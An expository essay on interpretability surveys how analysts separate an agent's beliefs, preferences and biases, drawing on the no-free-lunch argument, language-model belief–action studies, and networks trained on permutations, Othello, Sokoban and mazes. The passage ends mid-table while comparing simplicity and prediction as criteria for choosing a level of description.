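| Preferences change more slowly than beliefs | Most swapped labels, and a preferences module that has absorbed the rest of the agent | A "preferences" conduit that always carries the same signal |
| Changing the preferences changes what the agent does | The constant conduit | The minimiser that prefers salad |
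| The agent usually chooses what it prefers | The minimiser | Rival accounts of the agent's biases |
| Certain behaviours, which people have picked out, are biases | Accounts that treat those behaviours as preferences | Accounts that disagree about other behaviours |

Telling the modules apart depends heavily on the assumption that beliefs change faster than preferences, but this has exceptions. Someone can lose their appetite for cake in ten minutes and believe for a lifetime that Paris is in France. The assumption is even less reliable for language models. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that gave the model an evil character changed which tasks it preferred as quickly as a prompt could give it new information. An analyst who labelled the faster-changing module "beliefs" could easily get the labels the wrong way round.

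The assumption that agents usually choose what they prefer is hard to do without. Economists have long relied on a strong form of it to infer preferences from purchases. But if we assume that people *always* choose what they prefer, we have to treat every mistake as something they wanted. With the weaker assumption, we need to know which choices are the exceptions.

In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) gives an example where six accounts remain because they all predict exactly the same bids. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer first mentions a random number, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". The bidder offers more for milk chocolate, and offers more for both kinds after hearing a high number.

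| Which chocolate the bidder prefers | Why the number affects the bid | Why the words affect the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | They don't |
| Milk | The bidder enjoys naming similar numbers | They don't |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | The bidder enjoys naming similar numbers | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | The words change how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate |
| Dark | The bidder enjoys naming similar numbers | The words change how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate |

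More experiments would not by themselves rule out the enjoyment account, because we could add preferences to fit the results. For example, we could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming similar numbers might choose a low one so as to enjoy making a cheap bid, while someone unaware of the bias might choose at random. But if the bidder chose at random, we could say that the bidder also enjoys choosing at random. This sounds contrived to us because we already know a lot about people. Armstrong argues that a machine that starts without that knowledge can't get it from the bids.

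Armstrong therefore wants concepts of belief and preference so rich that hardly anything except a real belief or preference could fit them. For people, these concepts could include assumptions such as "sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises" or "a red face and shouting are signs of anger". *Learning human preferences* treats these assumptions as labelled examples that people have to supply. Armstrong also warns against conditions so strict that a sensible division fails because of one stray connection, or because two modules share some memory.

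In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to divide a brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples can't separate them.

People's judgements about these examples also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's statements about their own values depended on the order of the questions. People might still agree enough to rule out a minimiser, which nobody believes in, but their judgements are less likely to settle whether a particular habit is a bias or a preference.

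It isn't clear which examples to use for language models. They learned to write by imitating people, so we can't assume that signs of anger or a personal crisis mean the same thing in a model as in a person.

### Two objections and Armstrong's replies

The commenter who suggested that preferences might be a function only onlookers compute later noticed that we can always write a program that calculates the agent's preferences, deletes the result and then acts as before. If any program with the right behaviour is acceptable, this one qualifies, even though its preferences variable does nothing. The objection therefore applies only if we care about the agent's actual algorithm, as interpretability researchers do, and require its parts to affect its behaviour.

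In reply, Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, just as people use them to interpret each other. He says the robot's programmer could label the variables, but another labelling might be clearer or more useful to us. He adds that preferences might turn out to be a natural concept once carefully defined. If preferences are an interpretation, several interpretations may be acceptable, and the choice between them depends partly on what we want to do.

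*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* develops this by comparing two reasons for describing something as having preferences. Dennett recommends the description, which he calls the intentional stance, when it helps us predict what the thing will do. We take the "preference stance" to find out what someone's preferences are so that we can satisfy them. The purpose matters because describing the agent as a maximiser or as a minimiser predicts equally well that it will pick cake, but we should serve it cake only if it is a maximiser.

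Another commenter argued that good modules make a description shorter. A program with reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code, and the boundaries between the parts add little length. For example, when hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, we only have to change which net each team is aiming for if we have described its objective separately from its skills. Without that separation, we would have to describe all of its movements again. The commenter added that if people find it useful to treat agents as having preferences, an AI probably will too.

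Armstrong replies that the modules which give the shortest description probably aren't the ones that best separate preferences from everything else. People find some divisions simple because they already have a theory of how minds work, and an agent without that theory might not. He accepts that such an agent might still find them simple, and says the question needs empirical research.

The hockey example is a good answer to the claim that the shortest description would have no preferences module, because an agent that pursues different goals with the same skills is easier to describe if we separate the goals from the skills. But the example doesn't settle whether an agent wants what it pursues or the opposite. We could describe each team as wanting to concede goals and always doing the opposite of what it wants, and the description of the change at the second period would be just as short.

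### Beliefs and values in trained models

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the same three components in the language model GPT-OSS-20b. The model moved around a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

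To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position and the state of the key and door from its activations. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. They assumed that the model chooses each direction with probability

P(a) = exp(g(a)) / Σ exp(g(b)),

where g(a) is the value of the square that direction a leads to and the sum covers all four directions. If the values are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the model should choose the corresponding directions about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this formula fixes the planner in advance as a slightly noisy maximiser. That is how the researchers obtain one set of values instead of infinitely many, and it excludes the minimiser by assumption.

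They then measured the belief–action gap, which is the value of the best action given the estimated beliefs minus the value of the action the model took. The average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. But the probes identified the model's exact square in only 13.1% of unfamiliar states after reasoning, down from 34.8%. So reasoning made the model's actions fit its estimated beliefs and values better, although those estimated beliefs became less precise.

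Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action, not from missing information. The most direct evidence is three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards the wall anyway. This conclusion also relies on a structural assumption, because we could instead explain these cases by saying that the model likes bumping into walls, though hardly anyone would accept that explanation.

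The averages are weaker evidence. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing would get 25%. A large gap before reasoning could mean the model acted against its preferences, or that the researchers estimated those preferences badly. The gap also depends on which reward we fit. If the fitted reward gave every square the same value, the gap would be zero whatever the model did.

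These results also don't show that beliefs and preferences occupy separate modules. The researchers estimated both from activations at the same few tokens, and they didn't change a belief to see whether the model's actions changed in the predicted way. Instead, they tried to control the action directly by editing activations at a place where they could read how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with one action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original choice. An analyst who drew the boundary around the activations and left out the text would have missed much of what determined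 the action.

Without looking inside the model, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. This is very close to the commenter's function that only onlookers compute. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with secret roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do.

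They point out that a single number could encode any behaviour at all if we allowed any function from the number to the answers, much as an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm to any network. They therefore require a simple relationship. If z is the model's belief that a patient has the disease, the probability that it recommends a test is given by

logit P(test) = a + b × logit(z).

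The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. For a particular question, a and b describe the decision rule. The model is equally likely to recommend the test or not when its belief z satisfies logit(z) = −a/b. If a is 1.39 and b is 2, this happens at a belief of about 33%. The equation separates what the model believes from how strong that belief must be before it recommends the test.

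It would also allow a reversed reading, in which the model believes the opposite and acts against its beliefs. We can produce this reading by replacing z with 1 − z and changing the sign of b, without changing any predicted decision. Smolin and Wilder exclude it by requiring b to be positive and tying z to the probabilities that the model states. These structural assumptions are reasonable, and the results give them some support. In the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one group of answers ranked the others correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked well on kinds of decision and subject areas not used to fit it.

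Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a choice between two kinds of error, one worse than the other, and as a bet. When the decision was a bet, weaker models often required a higher probability before they would act, while the strongest models mostly did not. The higher requirement could reflect a bias or a preference for avoiding risk. The method can't distinguish the two from the models' answers, and Smolin and Wilder deliberately take no position.

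Other work looks for directions in activation space that represent preferences. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a direction that encodes whether a model is on the right track. After 50 models were trained to pick a particular word over three or four alternatives, the chosen word scored higher along this direction, even in ordinary sentences. Models that used their preferred words while writing code also explained the code less. The paper concludes that one representation of value is connected to both a model's preferences and its confidence about its task.

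Confidence that a task is going well is closer to a belief than to a preference, so neither label fits this direction by itself. This fits the usual meaning of "value" in reinforcement learning, a prediction of future reward, which depends on both what an agent expects to happen and how good that would be. There might still be other directions that separate the two, as there were for the motion and colour tasks in Saha and colleagues' networks, but an analyst would have to look for them.

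Preferences may not form a single category either. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares how models represent moral, economic and grammatical value, using their ratings of statements, their activations and the effects of removing directions. In many of the models, the three were more strongly correlated than they should have been. An analyst might find a direction that distinguishes kind acts from cruel ones and call it the model's moral preferences, even though it also partly tracks whether a sentence is grammatical.

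## Trained networks that received more than one description

Two teams studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations, and each found a different algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) recreated the set-up and concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. We can check both claims closely because the task comes from a well-understood branch of mathematics.

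### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation is a rule for rearranging things. Three cards in a row have six permutations. We can leave the cards alone, swap two of them (in three ways), or shift every card one place left or right, with the card at the end wrapping round. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of these six. If we swap the first two cards and then the last two, ABC becomes BAC and then BCA, which is a shift to the left. In the opposite order, ABC becomes ACB and then CAB, which is a shift to the right. A group is a set of reversible operations that we can combine in this way.

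Each network received two of the 120 permutations of five cards and had to pick the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

One way to find the answer uses matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The sign representation uses the single number 1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Three cards also have a representation with 2 × 2 matrices. If we put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shift is a rotation by 120° and each swap is a reflection. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones.

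Write ρ(g) for the matrix of the permutation g. If a and b are the two permutations and c is a possible answer, we can score c with

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, and the score is 2. For a wrong answer they multiply to a rotation by 120°, which scores −1, or a reflection, which scores 0. The right answer therefore always has the highest score.

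The other way follows individual cards. Doing nothing and swapping the first two cards are the two permutations that leave the card in place 3 where it is, and they form a smaller group, called a subgroup. If we follow each of them by swapping the first and last cards, we get the two permutations that move a card from place 3 to place 1, which form a coset of the subgroup. Every statement of the form "the card from this place ends up in that place" is true of exactly the permutations in one coset.

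A single neuron can test such a fact by subtraction. Suppose we want to know whether the card starting in place 1 ends up in place 3. The neuron receives 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether the first permutation moves this card to place 1, 2 or 3. It also receives −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the second permutation fills place 3 from place 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the sums of these two inputs.

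| First permutation moves the card to | Place 3 filled from place 1 | Place 3 filled from place 2 | Place 3 filled from place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Place 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Place 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when the card reaches place 3. The neuron's fixed rule also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. One of the two neurons is therefore active whenever the card ends up somewhere else, and the output layer can then lower the scores of all answers that put it in place 3.

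### Evidence for matrices and evidence for cosets

Chughtai and colleagues found that their main network used only two representations of the five-card group, the sign representation and the standard representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 output scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the standard matrix of the answer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that random guessing would give.

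Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. Over 99% of the neurons concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, and most did so almost perfectly, with input that hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't concentrate left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They then tested the idea that what matters is whether a neuron's two inputs cancel out.

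| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Replace the neurons' fixed rule with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change makes negative sums count as well, so one neuron can do what otherwise takes two. It reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which nobody would expect from the matrix account. Stander and colleagues also found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

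They explain the match with the traces by saying that the network in effect counts the cosets a possible answer shares with the right one. We can check with three cards that this count gives the same ranking.

| How the possible answer differs from the right one | Cards in the same place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 2 |
| By a swap | 1 | 0 |
| By a shift | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always the number of matching cards minus 1, and the same holds for five cards and the standard representation. We therefore can't use the output scores to determine which account is right. We can't use a list of what the network stores either, because the 16 entries of the standard matrix contain the same information as the 25 facts about which card goes where. The accounts differ over how the network gets from this information to the scores.

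### A test by guaranteed accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, noticed a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices for three cards move the corners of the triangle among themselves, and the standard matrices for five cards do the same with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, each neuron computes

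ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where x and y are the two permutations, b and b′ are two of these points, and a is a fixed direction. Each half of the formula measures how far along the direction a one of the points lies once a permutation has moved it. If a runs parallel to one side of the triangle, the three corners lie at equally spaced positions along it, like the 2, 0 and −2 in the example above.

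This explains both earlier findings. A neuron's input is constant on cosets because it depends only on which point the permutation leads to, and it uses a single representation because it is a weighted sum of that representation's matrix entries. Wu and colleagues prove that one input to one neuron has this form exactly when it has both properties. In their account, there is also at least one neuron for each pair of points, and all the neurons share the same direction a.

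It also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of points for the standard representation has 5 members, which requires 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10, which requires 100.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by measuring how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then works out the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also get that input right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program can't guarantee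 this. Anything the explanation leaves out increases the possible differences.

The researchers trained 100 networks on five cards. Testing every input showed an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The new account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, while the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The new account's guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of these failures occurred because either the direction *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of points had no neuron. Without the networks that had these problems, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

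The 0% doesn't prove the coset account false. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the informal explanation into a proof. But the result also reflects real gaps in the coset account, which doesn't specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets or what most of the output weights should be.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

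The two original accounts gave compatible descriptions of individual neurons, but both were incomplete about how the neurons combine. The unified account is also incomplete, since it does not explain some networks. Those networks also have neurons that concentrate on cosets and use single representations.

Later work has mostly described these networks in terms of representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, provided that the neurons square their input and the network sees every pair of permutations during training. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related task that networks with very small starting weights learn the representations one at a time. *Math for AI safety* (2026)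 points out that we still discover which representations a network has learned only after training, and that these vary with the random starting point.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) can narrow down the choice in advance. Networks on this task memorise their training examples quickly and only much later start to get new examples right. For five cards, the researchers calculated two sets of 16 dimensions in which a network could represent the permutations and solve the task. When they confined a network to one of these sets from the start, the median time to succeed on new examples fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. A basis made from cosets never worked when it covered only part of the set, but the full collection of cosets worked just as fast. We should expect this if complete lists of cosets and complete matrices are two ways of writing the same information.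 For unknown reasons, all twenty unconfined networks moved towards the set that coset circuits use.

Researchers had sorted networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, into two types, "clock" and "pizza", which appeared to use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that neurons in both types respond to approximate cosets, and describes both as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. The types still differ in their details, so whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the description.

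### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves, such as "A4", without being told that there is a board. It learns to predict which moves are legal.

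The original researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the pieces as "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent.

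| Kind of probe | Labels for a square | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 for a piece labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but can't multiply them together, so it can't recover the colour from a model that stores m and t separately. For the same reason, a model that stored colours would appear to encode "mine" and "yours" non-linearly.

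Both descriptions also passed an intervention test. In 1,000 positions, the researchers edited the model's activations as if one piece had changed sides, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors per position. Editing with the non-linear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding a "mine" or "yours" direction reduced it to 0.10. The test therefore confirms that the model uses its record of the board, but gives little reason to prefer one set of labels over the other.

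The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from how the model builds this record. Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. These heads therefore switch between black's moves and white's on every turn, and there is no obvious reason for a model that tracked colours to have them.

Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". They add an example from physics, where the gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of their distance. If a neuron's activation equals that square, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Under both descriptions of the Othello model, it has the same information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. The later description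 is better because it more accurately identifies which directions in activation space carry that information.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned very similar features.

### One board or many small rules?

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it has the whole board right. So the model doesn't always follow the division the probes suggest, in which a first part works out the board and a second part uses it to find the legal moves. Late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, the model may use a shortcut. But editing its representation of the board in late positions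 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so it still uses the board at that stage, and the two routes seem to operate in parallel.

Studying single neurons gives yet another description. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by earlier researchers, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies to only one part of the board. It also ignores who owned the pieces on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the move on A4 captures pieces in another direction. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake.

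Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

A move is often legal because of one particular line of pieces, such as a diagonal. To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules matched one line and compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching positions and 0.8% of the others. So the rules do identify what these neurons contribute. But the effect was usually much smaller, and they infer that the model has other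 ways of predicting the same moves.

The local rules are compatible with the description "the model keeps track of the board." That description is about the information in the model's activations, while the rules describe how some of its neurons produce and use that information. The post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* combines the two by defining rules in terms of the "mine" and "yours" directions, such as one for a row of "mine" pieces that ends in a "yours" piece.

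The rules would conflict with the stronger claim that the model works out the board by a single general procedure, which would treat a line of pieces the same way wherever it lay. A model that relies on separate rules for separate places could handle a pattern correctly in one corner and get it wrong in another. So far, the rules cover a little under half of the neurons in the layer where Singh and colleagues counted them, so neither a general procedure nor a collection of rules yet accounts for the whole model.

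### Plans in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible, and good players plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network called DRC that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or a description of the rules.

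Bush and colleagues chose concepts that a planner would need, trained probes to find them in the network's activations, and followed how plans formed there. They then intervened on these plans and confirmed that this affected the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra time to compute. The researchers say the process closely resembles a search that works from both ends at once.

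Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, divided a Sokoban network differently, into channels and kernels. Each channel holds one number for every square of the warehouse. Each kernel is a small set of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Some channels, which they call path channels, store future moves. The kernels extend the paths these moves form, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals.

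As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a box is in square 1 of a corridor, a wall blocks square 4, and a channel for "push right" holds a 1 wherever the plan includes that push.

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path starts at the box | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A kernel extends it | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The kernel extends it again | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
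| The wall's negative value spreads back | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| It spreads back again | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The network has now dropped the last two pushes, and a route that turns off at square 2 can take their place. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

The two descriptions support each other, since researchers who started from chosen concepts and researchers who started from the network's own parts both found a search from two ends. But the second division also reveals the network's knowledge of how each action changes a position in the game, which the first could miss. The kernels encode this knowledge in their weights, so someone who looked only at activations could find the plan without finding the beliefs behind it.

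The label "plan" could still be wrong. A network might predict its own future moves without using the predictions to choose them. Probes would then read the moves accurately, but changing the predictions would not affect what the agent did. Bush and colleagues' interventions count against this possibility. The label would also be in doubt if an intervention changed only the next move, because the channels would then hold an immediate choice rather than a plan. If we put a wall across the stored route, a real plan should change before the agent reaches the wall. If the channels kept the old route until the agent hit the wall, "habit" would be a better label.

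### Cheese or the top-right corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. Some of its channels track where the cheese is. One possible description is that the agent has a single goal, reaching the cheese, and uses these channels to determine where to go.

The researchers tested the channels with a form of interchange intervention, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the agent had only this goal and relied only on these channels, activations copied from a maze with cheese in the bottom right should have sent it there. In most of these trials, it went to the top right instead, where the goal had been in the past.

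This result is easier to explain if the agent has at least two tendencies, one towards the cheese and one towards the top right, than if it has a single goal of reaching the cheese. The second tendency would then have controlled its movement when the first received unusual input. If the agent had instead ignored the copied activations and relied on other information about the cheese, it should have gone to the real cheese.

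As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we can always find a goal that fits the behaviour. Here we could still describe the agent with a single goal by adding exceptions, for example "reach the cheese unless the signal is odd, in which case go to the top right". But we can't use such a goal to predict anything until we have watched the agent and filled in the exceptions.

The difference between the two readings is more useful when they are stated as claims about modules. If the tendencies are separate, disabling the cheese-tracking channels should leave an agent that still heads for the top right, and disabling some other part should leave an agent that goes only for cheese. That would be a double dissociation like those Saha and colleagues looked for. The swaps provide some evidence for the first result. The second requires a module for the top-right tendency, and the cheese-tracking channels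 can't serve as one.

A maze with one kind of cheese also makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned to seek. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 × 8 mazes in which the goal is an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, sometimes alongside a second object that earns no reward. An agent always rewarded for reaching a red cross might be seeking red things, crosses, or only red crosses, since all three would produce the same behaviour in training. If we then offer it a red ring and a blue cross, its choice can show whether it seeks red things or crosses. If the choice depends on which object is nearer, the agent probably seeks both, and a researcher who had labelled one module "the goal" would have to look for another.

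## Criteria for choosing a level of description

We could describe the maze-solving network by its weights, by its cheese-tracking channels or by its two tendencies. All three descriptions may be accurate, so we need another reason to prefer one. Philosophers and scientists have proposed choosing the description that is simplest, predicts best, works without lower-level details, or contains the strongest causes. Others think the choice depends on what we want the description for.

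### Simplicity

We can measure how simple a description is by counting the bits it takes to write it down, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The count has to cover everything someone would need to work out what the system did:

total length = length of the model + length of the map + length of the corrections.

The model is the high-level account, the map matches physical states to the model's states, and the corrections are a list of the model's errors.

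Putnam's rock shows why we have to count the length of the map as well as the length of the automaton's description. A two-state automaton has a very short description, so if we ignored the map, we would rate the rock an excellent computer. But the map has to assign each moment of the rock's history to state A or state B. Unless the rock's states happen to follow some simple rule, the map for a million-step computation needs a million entries.

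*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* ranks interpretations by simplicity. As in causal abstraction, an interpretation has to translate both states and interventions, and it has to get counterfactuals right. Among those that meet these requirements, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the one that can be specified by the shortest program.

This rule can settle some ties that interventions leave. Two divisions of the pair-matching network passed every test, and the rule favours the pair-by-pair one. It doesn't help with Shagrir's gate, because "above 5 volts" and "above 2.5 volts" are equally short, and so are the tables for AND and OR.

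We can also use description length to decide when to stop splitting features. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a code for sending activations, in which the sender names each active feature and gives its strength. For example, if naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits and giving its strength takes 7, each active feature takes 21 bits. For GPT-2, the paper reports a total of 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each.

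A larger dictionary needs fewer active features, but each one takes more bits to name. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for every possible text, and only one is active for any given text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, naming that feature would take about 15,600 bits. A dictionary of intermediate size gives the shortest code, so the analyst has a reason to prefer one size over another.

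The figure of 1,405 bits covers only the feature activations. It leaves out the dictionary and the SAE's errors. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a cost for each of these by minimising

‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + Σ ‖r_k‖∞.

X is the data, D is the dictionary and R gives the amount of each feature to use. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes activations. The last term penalizes each feature k according to its largest use anywhere in the data, so a feature that the code never uses adds no penalty.

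The shortest code can still have the wrong parts. In the example with three colours and three shapes, naming a colour and a shape separately, with a strength for each, takes about 2 × (2.6 + 7) = 19 bits. Naming one of nine combinations, such as "blue square", with a single strength takes about 3.2 + 7 = 10 bits. The larger dictionary has three extra entries, but these are stored only once, so over a long record it gives the shorter code. The sparsity penalty favoured combinations too. A cleverer code might avoid this, but then the result depends on our choice of code. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that an account that reverses all of someone's preferences is hardly any longer than the right one.

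### Prediction

A description that predicts well also saves bits, because we only have to write down its errors. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses this to define when a pattern is real. Its examples are pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to make five black bars, but changed some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but we could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions.

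| Share of dots that are wrong | Approximate bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the picture. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He adds that calling a picture "F" doesn't count as describing it with a single letter, because a system that can name every possible picture needs names 900 bits long.

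Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense because the intentional stance saves us an enormous amount of work, even if its predictions aren't exact. In chess, he says, treating your opponent as someone who wants to win usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves, so if there are 30, you still have three to consider.

How much inexactness to accept depends on our interests. Someone who wants a perfect copy of a picture needs the whole list of exceptions, while someone else may accept "five bars with 25% noise", which takes very few bits. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far beliefs are real on this view, and proposes judging a pattern by how short a program can interpret the physical system as having it, which again counts the complexity of the map from system to pattern.

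To decide whether a system is an agent at all, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of prediction. A device model says how the system reacts to its inputs. An agent model says what the system is trying to achieve and predicts that it will usually take a good step towards it. If we start out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)).

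The device model is clearly better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights.

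Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on the contents of the cell in front and its previous move. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, with four possible responses to each, which gives about 280 trillion sets of rules. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and makes occasional mistakes. The table gives −ln P(actions) for each model, which is lower when the model assigns the path a higher probability. Each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring model by about 2.7.

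| Path | Device | Agent | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
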